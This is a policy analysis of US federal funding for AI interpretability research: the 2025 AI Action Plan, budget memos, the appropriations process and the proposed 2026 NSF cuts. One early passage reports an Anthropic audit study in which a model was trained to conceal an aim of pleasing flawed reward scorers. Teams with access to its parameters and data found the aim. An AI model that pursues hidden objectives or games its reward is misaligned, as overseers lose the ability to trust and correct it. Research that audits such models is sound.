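# US federal funding for AI interpretability research and the proposed science budget cuts of 2025

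## Interpretability research and how the US government pays for it

In July 2025 the White House named AI interpretability, the effort to understand why AI systems do what they do, as a research priority in its AI Action Plan. Two months earlier it had asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university computer science, by more than half for fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. Decisions by Congress and the agencies, most of them made after the announcement, determined whether the priority brought researchers any money.

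### What interpretability researchers do

Interpretability research aims to make an AI system's behaviour, and the causes of that behaviour, understandable to people. It is needed because developers train a language model instead of writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model does its task well. These numbers have no labels, so an engineer can inspect all of them and still not know why the model gave one answer rather than another. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo that argues for more federal spending on the subject, calls such systems black boxes and likens interpretability to an MRI scan.

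Some methods look only at a model's behaviour. The researcher changes the input and checks whether the output changes, for example by removing a hint from an exam question and seeing whether the model still picks the same answer. These tests cost little and work on any model that a person can query, including one that a company offers only through a paid interface. However, they cover only the inputs the researcher tried, and two different internal causes can produce identical answers on all of those inputs.

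Mechanistic interpretability explains a model by examining its internal computations. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a large set. They then read the texts that activate a feature and guess what it represents (a place, a coding error, flattery). To test the guess, they turn the feature up or down and check whether the output changes as they predicted, which helps show whether the feature affects the output or is only correlated with it.

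The federation's memo uses the word "interpretability" only for work that examines a model's internals. Funding totals based on this narrow definition exclude grants for purely behavioural experiments, which the wide definition includes.

A 2025 experiment suggests that access to a model's parameters and training data can help researchers find hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks of the AI company Anthropic and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden aim of pleasing the automated scorers that developers use in training, even where those scorers are wrong. They then asked four teams, none of which knew the aim, to find it. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data. They used sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed.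 The sample is small, and the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the parameters, so the result does not show how much the mechanistic methods contributed.

Access to a model's internals is one of the main constraints on the work, though researchers are rarely billed for it. A company that charges per query returns the model's text but not its activations. Academics without a special agreement therefore work on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, and these tend to be weaker than the best closed models. Researchers also have to pay for computing power. A mechanistic study has to run the model over a large body of text, record the activations and often train a second network on them, so the cost grows with the size of the model. Salaries are another expense, and universities compete for researchers with the companies that build the models.

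The federation's memo argues for government funding partly by listing practical uses of interpretability research: correcting an outdated fact inside a model, removing a memorised secret, and blocking prompts that get round a model's safety rules. It cites a projection by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that reliable understanding of model internals could take five to ten years, and raises the concern that capabilities will arrive sooner. It also argues that federal research plans exist to support work that industry neglects because the commercial return comes late. This last argument is weaker than the others, since the memo credits the leading AI companies with recent milestones in the field. A stronger version would be that companies have little reason to fund outsiders who might check their claims.

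Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raised a more basic objection in 2025, arguing that a model's workings may be too complex to compress into an explanation that a person can follow. The memo acknowledges this scepticism and recommends that a safety strategy also include evaluations and control measures.

### The four agencies

Each US federal agency draws up its own research budget, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) explains, and there is no central research fund. Four agencies matter for interpretability.

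- **NSF** supports basic research and education in the sciences and engineering outside medicine. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) describes it as a major source of federal support for university research, especially in the social sciences, mathematics and computer science. It mostly makes grants: researchers propose a project, outside scientists review it, and the university receives the money.
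- **DARPA**, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. Its programme managers set a technical goal and hire teams from universities and companies to reach it, usually through contracts or other negotiated agreements with milestones. It leads AI Forge, the programme that carries out the Action Plan's recommendation on interpretability.
- **NIST**, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, belongs to the Commerce Department and works on measurement and standards. It spends much of its budget on its own staff and laboratories, and it also signs research agreements with companies and universities. CAISI, the government's AI testing and standards centre, is part of NIST.
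- **The Department of Energy** funds the physical sciences, the national laboratories and some of the world's largest supercomputers. Contractors run most of the laboratories under long-term contracts, and the department also makes grants to universities.

### Following $10 million from request to award

Suppose that officials at NSF want to spend $10 million on university grants for mechanistic interpretability.

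A White House priority helps only at the start of the budget process. As the Federation of American Scientists describes it, the White House puts interpretability on a list of strategic priorities, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies to align their budgets with the list. The agencies then include interpretability in their proposals. OMB reviews the proposals and can reduce or remove the $10 million. If any of it remains, it goes into the president's annual **budget request**, which is due to Congress in early February. *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* (Saturno, 2023) calls the president's budget "only a request to Congress". Congress may ignore it or fund something the president left out.

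The next step may be an **authorisation**, a law that sets up a programme or permits a level of funding. An authorisation provides no funding by itself, and Congress has no duty to fund what it has authorised (Saturno and Lynch, 2023, *The Appropriations Process*). If Congress authorised NSF to spend $10 million a year on interpretability, NSF would not yet have any of that money. For fiscal 2026, Congress had authorised $17.8 billion for NSF, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it appropriated $8.8 billion. The imaginary programme could also skip this step, because an agency's general legal power to support research already implies permission for Congress to fund it.

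An agency gets its money through an **appropriation**, a law that lets it commit a stated sum. Congress is supposed to pass twelve appropriations bills each year. One bill funds both NSF and NIST, the defence bill funds DARPA, and the energy and water bill funds the Department of Energy. When agencies funded by different bills share a programme, one agency's share of the money can therefore be in place while the other's waits on a different committee.

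The House and Senate must agree on identical text, and the $10 million will probably not appear in it, because Congress appropriates lump sums to broad accounts. NSF's main research account received about $7.2 billion in fiscal 2025, roughly 700 times the size of the hypothetical programme. A sum this small is more likely to appear in the report that a committee writes to accompany its bill. Saturno and Lynch note that agencies tend to follow these reports, but a report binds an agency only where the law incorporates it. If neither text mentions interpretability, NSF can decide whether to spend $10 million, $2 million or nothing on it.

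An **obligation** is the agency's binding commitment of appropriated money, for example when it signs a grant or a contract. OMB first releases the funds in instalments, so NSF may not be able to commit the full sum as soon as the law passes. If delays keep the agency from obligating money by the end of the fiscal year, that money lapses unless Congress has allowed longer.

Agencies normally may not refuse to obligate money that Congress has appropriated, but some money is still cancelled or diverted at this stage. Congress appropriated $234 million for NSF's major research equipment and facilities in fiscal 2025 and designated it as emergency spending. President Trump decided that the purpose was not an emergency and cancelled the money. When funding lapsed in autumn 2025, the administration directed the Defense Department to pay troops with uncommitted funds from the previous year. According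 to the Congressional Research Service, about $8 billion of that reportedly came from research, development and testing.

The **award** identifies who will receive the money. NSF publishes a call for proposals, reviewers rank the proposals, and ten university groups win $1 million each. An agency can award a grant and obligate the money with one signature, but the amounts may differ, because the agency may announce a five-year award at its full value and commit the money a year at a time. The Treasury then makes payments as the groups hire people and run experiments. Even at this stage, the agency can end the programme early by terminating grants. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed reported grant terminations, frozen funds and staff cuts among the things that could disrupt agencies' spending for the rest of the fiscal year.

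### Continuing resolutions

Congress almost never finishes its spending bills by 1 October, when the fiscal year starts. When it is late, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, mostly at the previous year's funding rate. Without one, the affected agencies have to stop most of their work. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025) found that Congress had used them in all but three of the 49 fiscal years since 1977. From fiscal 1998 to fiscal 2025, they covered an average of 118 days before Congress completed the year's bills. In fiscal 2025, Congress passed a single full-year continuing resolution in place of all twelve bills.

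The usual ban on "new starts" is a bigger problem for new research than the funding rate. A typical resolution forbids agencies to use the money to begin or resume any project or activity that was not funded the year before. It also tends to bar grants that would pre-empt Congress's final decision on the year's spending. The Congressional Research Service reported that, before fiscal 2018 began, the Defense Department had identified about 75 weapons programmes that the ban would delay.

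Congress can exempt a particular programme from the ban on new work by writing an exception, known as an anomaly. An agency that still has money from an earlier year can also, in some circumstances, use it to start something new. What counts as new is open to argument. NSF could probably defend an extra round of interpretability grants, within a line of research it already funds, more easily than a programme with its own name and budget line.

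Fiscal 2027 began under a stopgap funding law, which Trump signed on 2 September 2026. It holds most programmes at fiscal 2026 levels until 11 December and, as usual, bars activities that had no fiscal 2026 money (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). By 30 November the House had passed three of the twelve regular bills and the Senate none (IBTimes UK, *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*). Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, told reporters that he heard nobody talking about finishing the bills, only about another stopgap into February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House had suggested that the next stopgap run until 31 March and had sent Congress its list of anomalies, which are requested exceptions to the stopgap's terms (CBS News, *Congress returns with short timeline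 to avoid government shutdown*).

If Congress accepts that date, half of fiscal 2027 will have passed before a new $10 million programme can start on that year's money. OMB would still have to release the funds, and NSF would have to review proposals and sign grants. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the resolution could instead run to the end of September 2027. A new programme without an anomaly would then have to wait until at least fiscal 2028.

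## What the policy documents promise

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 under the names of Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto adviser; and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, in his second role as national security adviser. A member of the team behind the Plan wrote that day in *America's AI Action Plan*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the team had asked what the government should do "with the tools we have in front of us now". Officials who plan around their existing powers and budgets have little reason to specify new funding, and the Plan's passage on interpretability contains no new funding figures.

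### The passage on interpretability

In AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy documents, the passage is headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" and contains five sentences of reasoning and three recommendations. Control means keeping an AI system within limits that people set. Robustness here means a system's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail.

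Engineers know in general how large language models work but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, so they find it hard to predict what any given system will do. The argument is that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake, and that fundamental breakthroughs would therefore let the United States get more out of AI in national security.

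This argument is about adoption. In the passage, the White House does not mention models with hidden aims or outsiders who might want to check a company's claims. The Federation of American Scientists made a similar argument in its earlier memo, citing a 2021 warning from the National Security Commission on AI that if people think AI systems are unreliable, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not trust them and Congress will not fund them.

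The weakest step in the argument is from explanation to prediction, because an engineer who can explain one output afterwards cannot necessarily predict the next. A defence official who mainly wants to know how often a model fails might learn more by testing it on thousands of realistic cases, and the Plan has a separate section on using evaluations to measure reliability. An agency could therefore serve the stated purpose of dependable AI in high-stakes work while funding little interpretability research.

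The White House also did not define "interpretability". Its complaint that the "inner workings" of AI systems are poorly understood suggests mechanistic research, but an agency can also count behavioural experiments towards the priority.

The three recommendations are:

- DARPA should lead a technology development programme, in collaboration with CAISI and NSF, to advance interpretability, control and adversarial robustness.
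- The next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which is supposed to guide federal investment in AI research, should give priority to fundamental advances in the same fields.
- The Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF and academic partners should coordinate a hackathon, in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use and security flaws.

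None of these recommendations comes with funding or a deadline, and some are clearer than others about who must act. DARPA's role is clear. The recommendation on the Strategic Plan names no one, although elsewhere in the document the White House makes OSTP responsible for publishing the plan. The hackathon involves five federal bodies but has no leader, so each can reasonably wait for the others to act.

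The White House could have been more specific, as it was in the section on evaluations, which recommends that CAISI hold meetings at least twice a year. That recommendation is modest, but anyone can check whether CAISI has followed it.

### Four strengths of commitment

Official documents can back a research topic with very different force. It helps to separate four strengths:

1. **Naming a topic.** Officials list the subject as important. No particular agency has to do anything about it.
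2. **Assigning an agency.** Officials make an identifiable body responsible for a task, so that Congress or the press can later ask whether it did the work.
3. **Requesting funds.** The president asks Congress for a stated sum for the topic.
4. **Binding funds in law.** Congress appropriates money and reserves a stated part of it for the topic.

The recommendation to DARPA assigns the work to an agency, and the hackathon recommendation does so less firmly. The recommendation on the Strategic Plan gives OSTP a document to write. For researchers, it amounts to a promise that a second document will also name the topic.

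Authorisations fit the scale awkwardly, because they are laws but provide no money. In January 2026 a subcommittee of the House Science Committee questioned Kratsios about the Plan. The committee's hearing charter, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), lists one purpose of the hearing as informing legislation to reauthorise the National AI Initiative Act, the main law on coordinating federal AI research. If Congress wrote interpretability into such a bill, it could assign the work to an agency permanently and permit spending on it.

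### The budget memos

OMB and OSTP send agencies an annual memo on research priorities. The Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), which lobbies for research funding, writes in *Trump Administration Releases FY 2027 R&D Priorities Memo* that the memo is meant to inform the budget requests agencies are preparing. The fiscal 2026 request had gone to Congress before the AI Action Plan existed, so the fiscal 2027 memo, dated 23 September 2025, was an early chance to get the new priority into a budget.

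*Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025) lists "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" among four areas of emphasis for fundamental AI research. (Russell Vought directs OMB.) AI is one of six technologies under the first of the memo's five budget priorities, and the rest of the memo covers subjects as varied as polar research, missile defence, chronic disease and human missions to Mars. The memo doesn't specify an amount of funding for interpretability or assign the work to an agency.

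McKenzie and Zhang (2025), in *FYI science policy briefs*, wrote that the memo "will not directly influence federal spending". This is right, but the memo can still affect spending indirectly when OMB reviews the agencies' proposals. An NSF official who wants money for interpretability can point to a document that OMB's director signed.

In the same memo, Vought and Kratsios warned agencies that they might have to reorganise and consolidate programmes as funding levels changed, which limits how much that argument can achieve. The president then proposed cutting NSF by more than half in his fiscal 2027 request, according to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?*. Under a budget like that, being on the list would mostly help a programme lose less money than others.

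*Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), the successor memo for fiscal 2028, came out on 21 July 2026 and does not mention interpretability. Kratsios and Vought asked agencies to support foundational mathematics and computer science, such as cryptography, optimisation, statistics and the measurement of uncertainty. Their national mission for AI is the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research by using AI as a scientific tool. The day after the memo, the White House announced more than $5 billion for Genesis. The interpretability passage in 2025 came with no comparable funding announcement.

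An agency can still fund interpretability under the newer memo, but its officials have to make the case themselves. Kratsios and Vought wrote that Genesis would avoid crowding fields of AI research where private capital is already abundant, and told agencies to favour work that industry is unlikely to do alone. Budget examiners could cite this guidance against funding interpretability, because the leading AI companies have their own teams, or in favour of it, because companies are unlikely to pay for independent checks on their models.

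The Atlantic Council calls the annual memo a "bureaucratic cudgel" because agencies with at least $3 billion in research funding had 90 days, until 19 October 2026, to submit action plans. But the plans cover only how agencies fund science, such as longer grants, faster reviews and prizes. Kratsios and Vought explicitly left budget formulation out of them. Agencies choose research topics through the ordinary budget process and account for the guidance "as appropriate". The action plans therefore would not have had to cover interpretability even if the memo had mentioned it.

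The topic returned a month later in the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which lists "Interpretability and control" among 12 AI subfields. The strategy tells relevant agencies to keep a dedicated focus on AI and the other critical technologies, but this instruction applies to each technology as a whole, and the subfields are described as illustrations. The CHIPS and Science Act requires OSTP to submit the strategy, but that requirement does not oblige anyone to fund its contents.

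The White House describes this strategy as consistent with the fiscal 2028 memo, so the July omission probably does not mean it has decided to drop interpretability. The subject may now be treated more as a defence concern than a general scientific one, as part of a division of labour. More detail could follow because OSTP and the National Security Council still have to coordinate separate strategies for the listed technologies, including AI, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026).

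### The Strategic Plan

The National AI R&D Strategic Plan is a different document, and the Action Plan's promise about it is still unfulfilled. The latest edition appears to be the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), from the Biden administration. It kept the eight strategies of the 2019 edition and added a ninth, on international collaboration.

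The Trump administration began a rewrite before it published the Action Plan. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), from the office that coordinates federal computing research, records a public comment period that ran from 29 April to 29 May 2025. The new edition was meant to plan federal research for the next three to five years. In July 2025 the White House still described it as forthcoming.

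Sixteen months after the White House recommended including interpretability in the next edition of the Strategic Plan, that edition has apparently not been published. OSTP's ten most recent news items in late November 2026, which go back to 22 May, include a report on reforming science, funding for Genesis and agreements with Finland and Sweden, but no Strategic Plan.

| Document | Date | Treatment of interpretability | Strength of commitment |
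|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan: DARPA-led programme | July 2025 | One of three fields for the programme | Assigns an agency |
| AI Action Plan: hackathon | July 2025 | Tests of AI systems, including for transparency | Assigns five federal bodies, without a leader |
| AI Action Plan: Strategic Plan | July 2025 | A priority for the next edition | Names the topic |
| Fiscal 2027 memo, Vought and Kratsios | September 2025 | Among four areas of emphasis in fundamental AI research | Names the topic |
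| Fiscal 2028 memo, Kratsios and Vought | July 2026 | Absent | None |
| National security strategy, White House | August 2026 | One of 12 illustrative AI subfields | Names the topic |
| New Strategic Plan | Apparently unpublished | None yet | None yet |

None of these documents requests funds for interpretability, and none could bind funds in law.

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found a similar pattern across the whole Action Plan. The think tank checked all 103 recommendations against the public record as of 27 August 2026. It counted seven as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, and it could not verify the other 33. Agencies had done best where they could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and worse where they needed appropriations, construction or sustained cooperation with each other. The Strategic Plan is a document,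 so it should have been among the easier promises to keep.

### What outside groups wanted and what they got

The Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, addressed the Strategic Plan directly a month before the Action Plan appeared. CNAS (2025) asked federal agencies to fund high-risk projects on robustness, reliability, interpretability and explainability. It wanted the government to focus on research that companies have no commercial incentive to pursue or publish, and it also based its case on military operations. The White House adopted much of this reasoning, but it recommended launching a programme rather than asking agencies to fund research, and it left the funding unspecified.

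Besides research money, the Federation of American Scientists had asked for a shared repository of interpretability techniques and for research agreements under which AI companies and interpretability groups would test critical systems. It also wanted agencies to prefer interpretable AI when they buy systems for high-stakes uses. In its response to the Action Plan, the federation welcomed the research agenda and repeated its requests on purchasing and research agreements.

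The purchasing idea deserves more attention than it got. Federal contracts could give companies a commercial reason to make their models easier to explain, without a new research programme. In the Action Plan, the White House wants agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", but the passage on interpretability doesn't cover purchasing.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was more enthusiastic, writing that "a call for major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness was central to the Plan. The heading begins with the word "Invest", so "call" is fair, but "major" is the group's addition. The passage gives no amount, no comparison with current spending and no instruction to request more.

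The phrase "at the heart" is also hard to defend. The interpretability passage is one of 15 headings under the first of three pillars in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, and it contains three of the Plan's 103 recommendations. According to the Wilson Center, Kratsios summarised the Plan for the House Science Committee in January 2026 as removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

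Raj Korpan, writing for Brookings, argued that the administration was giving NSF a long list of duties, including investment in interpretable AI, while "gutting" the agency that had to perform them. He somewhat overstates NSF's role in interpretability, since the recommendation puts DARPA in charge and makes NSF a collaborator. His wider point is stronger, because NSF needs programme officers, reviewers and grant money to act on any priority, and a policy document provides none of them.

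### Why an unfunded priority could still matter

Congress leaves most choices of research topic to the agencies, so a statement from the White House can help programme managers and reviewers even when no money comes with it. A manager can cite it to defend a new programme to superiors, and a reviewer can use it to choose between two equally good proposals.

The administration wants to give programme officers more freedom. Kratsios and Vought recommend giving them "genuine discretion" to define problems and build a portfolio of projects. They also suggest trying "golden tickets", which would let one reviewer recommend an unconventional proposal that a panel might turn down. The more an agency relies on individual judgement, the more it matters which topics its staff believe their superiors favour.

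Naming a topic as a priority might also protect existing grants. The Atlantic Council reports that OMB has proposed rules under which agencies could terminate awards that no longer serve "agency priorities", and senior political appointees would see every proposal before a funding decision. If OMB adopts them, a laboratory working on a topic that the White House has named will be able to cite that priority to defend its grants. Dropping off the list, as interpretability did in July 2026, would then do more harm to a field.

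DARPA provides the best evidence so far that the Action Plan changed what an agency did. In its report on AI Forge, the programme it leads, DARPA (2026) names interpretability, control and adversarial robustness as its three research areas and cites the Plan as the source of those priorities, which closely match the Plan's recommendation. A Department of War release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, lists AI Forge at $40 million but gives no period or source of funds. DARPA's citation is still weak proof that the Plan led to the programme, because officials have good reason to attach a White House priority to work they already wanted to do.

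The timing of announcements can also mislead. The American Institute of Physics reported that, just after the Plan appeared, NSF said it would unveil several initiatives within weeks, including new funding for its AI research institutes. An agency cannot design a funding programme that fast, so NSF must have already been preparing most of these initiatives, and the Plan gave it a good occasion to announce them.

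Records of what officials intended before July 2025 would be better evidence. If draft budgets or internal plans showed that DARPA had meant to spend the same money on another subject, there would be a strong case that the Plan's priority changed its spending. Calls for proposals could also help. Instructions for reviewers to score interpretability higher would be stronger evidence than a quotation from the Plan in the introduction.

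Award data could show a broader effect if interpretability's share of new AI grants before and after the Plan were compared with the share of a similar topic that the White House did not name. The comparison would have to classify projects by the methods they use rather than by keywords alone, because applicants quickly learn which words to put in an abstract.

The fiscal 2028 memo, which gives general guidance to agencies, no longer lists interpretability, but the national security strategy still does. This difference can also be used to test whether such lists influence spending. If they do, interpretability's share of new awards should hold steady at DARPA and fall at NSF. Fiscal 2028 begins in October 2027, so the data needed for this test is at least a year away.

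## The fiscal 2026 request: deep cuts with AI research held level

The fiscal 2026 request reached Congress in two parts. On 2 May 2025 the White House published an outline that would have cut non-defence spending by $163 billion, or 22.6%, according to GovCIO Media's *President's FY2026 Budget Request Puts Big Bets on Tech*. The outline proposed $3.9 billion for NSF but would have kept AI and quantum research at current levels, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). NSF's detailed tables followed on 30 May. Interpretability was not yet a White House priority, so these tables show how it might have fared under a general preference for AI.

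### NSF's budget and its awards

In its *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* (2025), the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked for $3.903 billion, 56.9% less than the $9.060 billion in its fiscal 2024 plan. NSF had not yet published how it would divide its fiscal 2025 money among its directorates, which fund particular fields, so comparisons by directorate use fiscal 2024 as the baseline.

The request would have cut the directorate for computer and information science and engineering (CISE) by 65%, from $989 million to $346 million, according to the National Science Foundation's summary table. The directorates for engineering and for science education would each have lost 75%.

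Under the request, NSF expected to fund 7% of competing proposals, down from 26%, the Congressional Research Service reported. Those rates cover fellowships, equipment and conferences as well as research. For research grants alone, the rate would have fallen from 24% to 6%, according to the American Educational Research Association's *FY 2026 Budget Request Includes Deep Cuts for Federal Research Agencies* (2025). If the number of proposals had stayed the same, NSF would have made roughly three-quarters fewer awards.

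The number of awards would have shrunk faster than the budget partly because the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave its facilities some protection. Research infrastructure within NSF's main research account would have fallen by 38%, according to the agency's figures, while the rest of that account, which includes most grants, would have fallen by about 67%.

NSF was already turning away good proposals before these cuts. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then its director, testified in 2021 that it could fund only half of the proposals that deserved support. If that was still true in fiscal 2024, a 7% funding rate would have covered only about one in seven deserving proposals.

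### NIST and the Department of Energy

The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, would have spent 19% less on research and development, according to the Congressional Research Service. The White House wanted more money for the department's trade enforcement, including an extra $122 million for the bureau that handles export controls.

Funding for NIST's AI research would have stayed nearly flat. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026), a White House report on federal computing research, lists $55.5 million for fiscal 2025 and $54.1 million in the fiscal 2026 request. These sums cover AI research across NIST, not just CAISI.

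The request would have cut R&D at the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which funds basic physical science, by 10%, from $7.7 billion to $6.9 billion, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal budget authority for General science and basic research (251) R&D*. The supplement shows the department's AI research, outside its nuclear weapons agency, falling by 20% from fiscal 2025, though the request is 10% above the fiscal 2024 level. The comparison for NSF also depends on the starting year.

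### NSF's AI total

The National Science Foundation's *NSF Administration Priorities and Crosscutting Research Topics Summary* lists $635.65 million for AI in the fiscal 2024 plan and $655.23 million in the fiscal 2026 request. The fiscal 2025 column is blank. NSF adds up these totals itself, and Congress had not appropriated either sum for AI.

The increase is $19.58 million, or 3.1%, over two years. It would be a cut in real terms if inflation exceeded about 1.5% a year, so "held level" describes the request more accurately than "increased".

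According to a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the National Science Foundation's request, the AI funding "may have overlap with other topics and programs". NSF planned to spend $284.5 million on AI in CISE and another $77.0 million there on quantum science, wireless, manufacturing, microelectronics and biotechnology. The total, $361.6 million, is about $15 million more than CISE's whole budget, so NSF must have counted some dollars under two or more topics. Adding up the topic totals would therefore overstate what NSF planned to spend.

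With that caution, AI's share of NSF's budget is simple to calculate:

- **Fiscal 2024 plan:** $635.65 million out of $9,060 million, or 7.0%.
- **Fiscal 2026 request:** $655.23 million out of $3,903.15 million, or 16.8%.
- **Everything else:** from $8,424 million to $3,248 million, a fall of 61%.

AI's share rises almost entirely because the rest of NSF shrinks. If the AI total had stayed at its 2024 level, its share would still have reached 16.3%.

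The White House's supplement, by contrast, lists NSF's AI research at $825 million in fiscal 2024, $890 million in fiscal 2025 and $517 million in the request, using figures that agencies supplied. By these figures, the request would have cut NSF's AI research by 37% from 2024 and by 42% from 2025.

Part of the gap arises because NSF's own AI total includes $35 million for its education directorate, which has no money in the request's total for federal computing research. That explains only about a quarter of the $139 million difference between the two figures for fiscal 2026. The council also notes that actual spending in priority areas tends to exceed requests, because agencies receive and fund more proposals there than they planned. Comparing past spending with a request can therefore exaggerate a cut. This probably explains some of the fall, but NSF also compares a 2024 plan with a request,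 and its total shows no fall.

Neither count comes with a list of grants, so outsiders cannot tell which is more accurate. The safest reading is that NSF planned to protect an AI research total that it had calculated itself, and that another official count of AI research at the agency did not stay level.

Across all the agencies the supplement covers, AI research funding would have fallen from about $4.2 billion in fiscal 2025 to $2.8 billion in the request, a drop of one third. The National Institutes of Health and NSF together account for most of the drop. GovCIO Media quotes the White House as promising AI and quantum funding "at key agencies", which was a narrower promise than protecting all federal AI research.

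### How computer science could lose 65% while AI held

The AI total combines spending from almost every part of NSF. CISE supplied 54% of it in fiscal 2024 and would have supplied 43% under the request. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars, and each pair shows the fiscal 2024 plan, then the fiscal 2026 request. The last column is based on the assumption that each directorate's AI money is part of its own budget.

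| Directorate | Whole budget | AI total | AI as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science (CISE) | 989.4 → 346.3 | 342.2 → 284.5 | 35% → 82% |
| Engineering | 740.8 → 185.2 | 77.8 → 83.2 | 11% → 45% |
| Mathematical and physical sciences | 1,554.2 → 515.3 | 73.1 → 90.1 | 5% → 17% |
| Technology, innovation and partnerships | 617.9 → 350.0 | 72.2 → 72.2 | 12% → 21% |
| Science education | 1,154.3 → 288.4 | 35.0 → 35.0 | 3% → 12% |
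| Biology | 789.6 → 224.9 | 20.0 → 50.0 | 3% → 22% |
| Social and behavioural sciences | 290.3 → 94.0 | 12.4 → 15.0 | 4% → 16% |
| Geosciences, including polar programmes | 1,577.1 → 873.6 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 0.1% → 3% |
| Integrative activities | 430.0 → 177.7 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.2% → 0.6% |

Most of CISE's proposed cut was to work outside AI, where funding would have dropped from $647 million to $62 million, or by about 90%. Its AI funding would have fallen by $57.6 million, or 17%.

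Other directorates more than made up for that fall. Biology planned $30 million more for AI, geosciences about $22 million more, and mathematical and physical sciences $17 million more. Smaller increases in engineering and the social sciences brought the gains to $77.2 million, or $19.6 million after subtracting CISE's loss.

These directorates would have raised their AI spending while their overall budgets fell sharply. Biology would have lost 71% of its budget and more than doubled its AI total. It could have done this by starting new AI projects, by favoring ordinary proposals that use AI, or by reclassifying other work as AI. NSF's tables do not distinguish between these possibilities.

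The AI label is broad enough that a good deal of research could be reclassified under it. NSF's AI chapter includes semiconductors, robotics, networking, software engineering, cybersecurity and applications of AI in farming and health. A biologist who uses a neural network to classify cells could reasonably count as doing AI research, but the project would add little to our understanding of how neural networks work. Moving money from computer science to biology is therefore likely to shift funding from studying AI towards using it.

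The pattern of cuts also suggests that officials set targets for the favoured topics. CISE's spending on manufacturing, wireless, microelectronics and biotechnology would each have fallen by 65%, the same as the directorate's overall cut. Every directorate that funded quantum science in fiscal 2024 would have spent the same amount on it again, to the nearest $10,000. Figures this regular probably didn't come from a project-by-project forecast. They look more like targets that programme staff would have had to meet later by choosing and labelling grants.

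### Would a protected AI total have protected interpretability?

Although interpretability is a branch of AI research, it would have avoided harm from the cuts only if NSF counted it within its AI total, its share of that total stayed fixed, and the field kept the students and general grants it relies on.

NSF probably counts interpretability within the AI total. In the AI chapter of its request, it promises to support "explainability and robustness of AI-based decision-making", and elsewhere it describes its aim as "trustworthy AI". Explainability usually means giving people usable reasons for a system's decisions, which need not involve the model's internal computations. It overlaps with interpretability, especially when interpretability is defined broadly enough to include behavioural experiments.

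The chapter gives no separate amount for explainability, which it mentions in one sentence with more than a dozen other subjects. NSF also gives no rule there for what counts toward the total. A mechanistic study of a language model would almost certainly count, so the lack of a rule matters more for knowing what other work is included.

Nothing in the request supports the assumption that interpretability would keep a fixed share of the AI total, and the movement of money between directorates counts against it. Interpretability is mainly computer science, and CISE's part of the AI total would have shrunk by 17%.

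Suppose that CISE spent $10 million on interpretability in fiscal 2024. The outcome depends heavily on which budget the subject follows:

- If it had kept its share of NSF's whole AI total, it would have received $10.3 million.
- If it had kept its share of CISE's AI money, it would have received $8.3 million.
- If it had followed NSF's AI research as the White House supplement counts it, it would have received about $6.3 million.
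- If it had followed CISE's whole budget, it would have received $3.5 million.

The second is the most natural guess, because CISE's staff would divide CISE's AI money. Even that may be too generous, since NSF had already committed to other uses of the AI total. It called its AI research institutes, which are large centres at universities, "central" to its fundamental research. It also promised to continue AI education and the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data.

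At least $34 million of the $284.5 million CISE planned for AI would have had to go to infrastructure. CISE's total budget was $346.3 million, and $96.2 million of that was for infrastructure, which left $250.1 million for everything else. The infrastructure money would still have helped interpretability researchers who needed computing power, but it would not have paid their salaries.

NSF could have protected interpretability research. Tripling a $10 million interpretability effort would have taken about 3% of the AI total, and nothing in the AI chapter rules that out. Holding the AI total level made such a choice affordable, but NSF would still have had to choose interpretability over robotics, AI hardware or another research institute.

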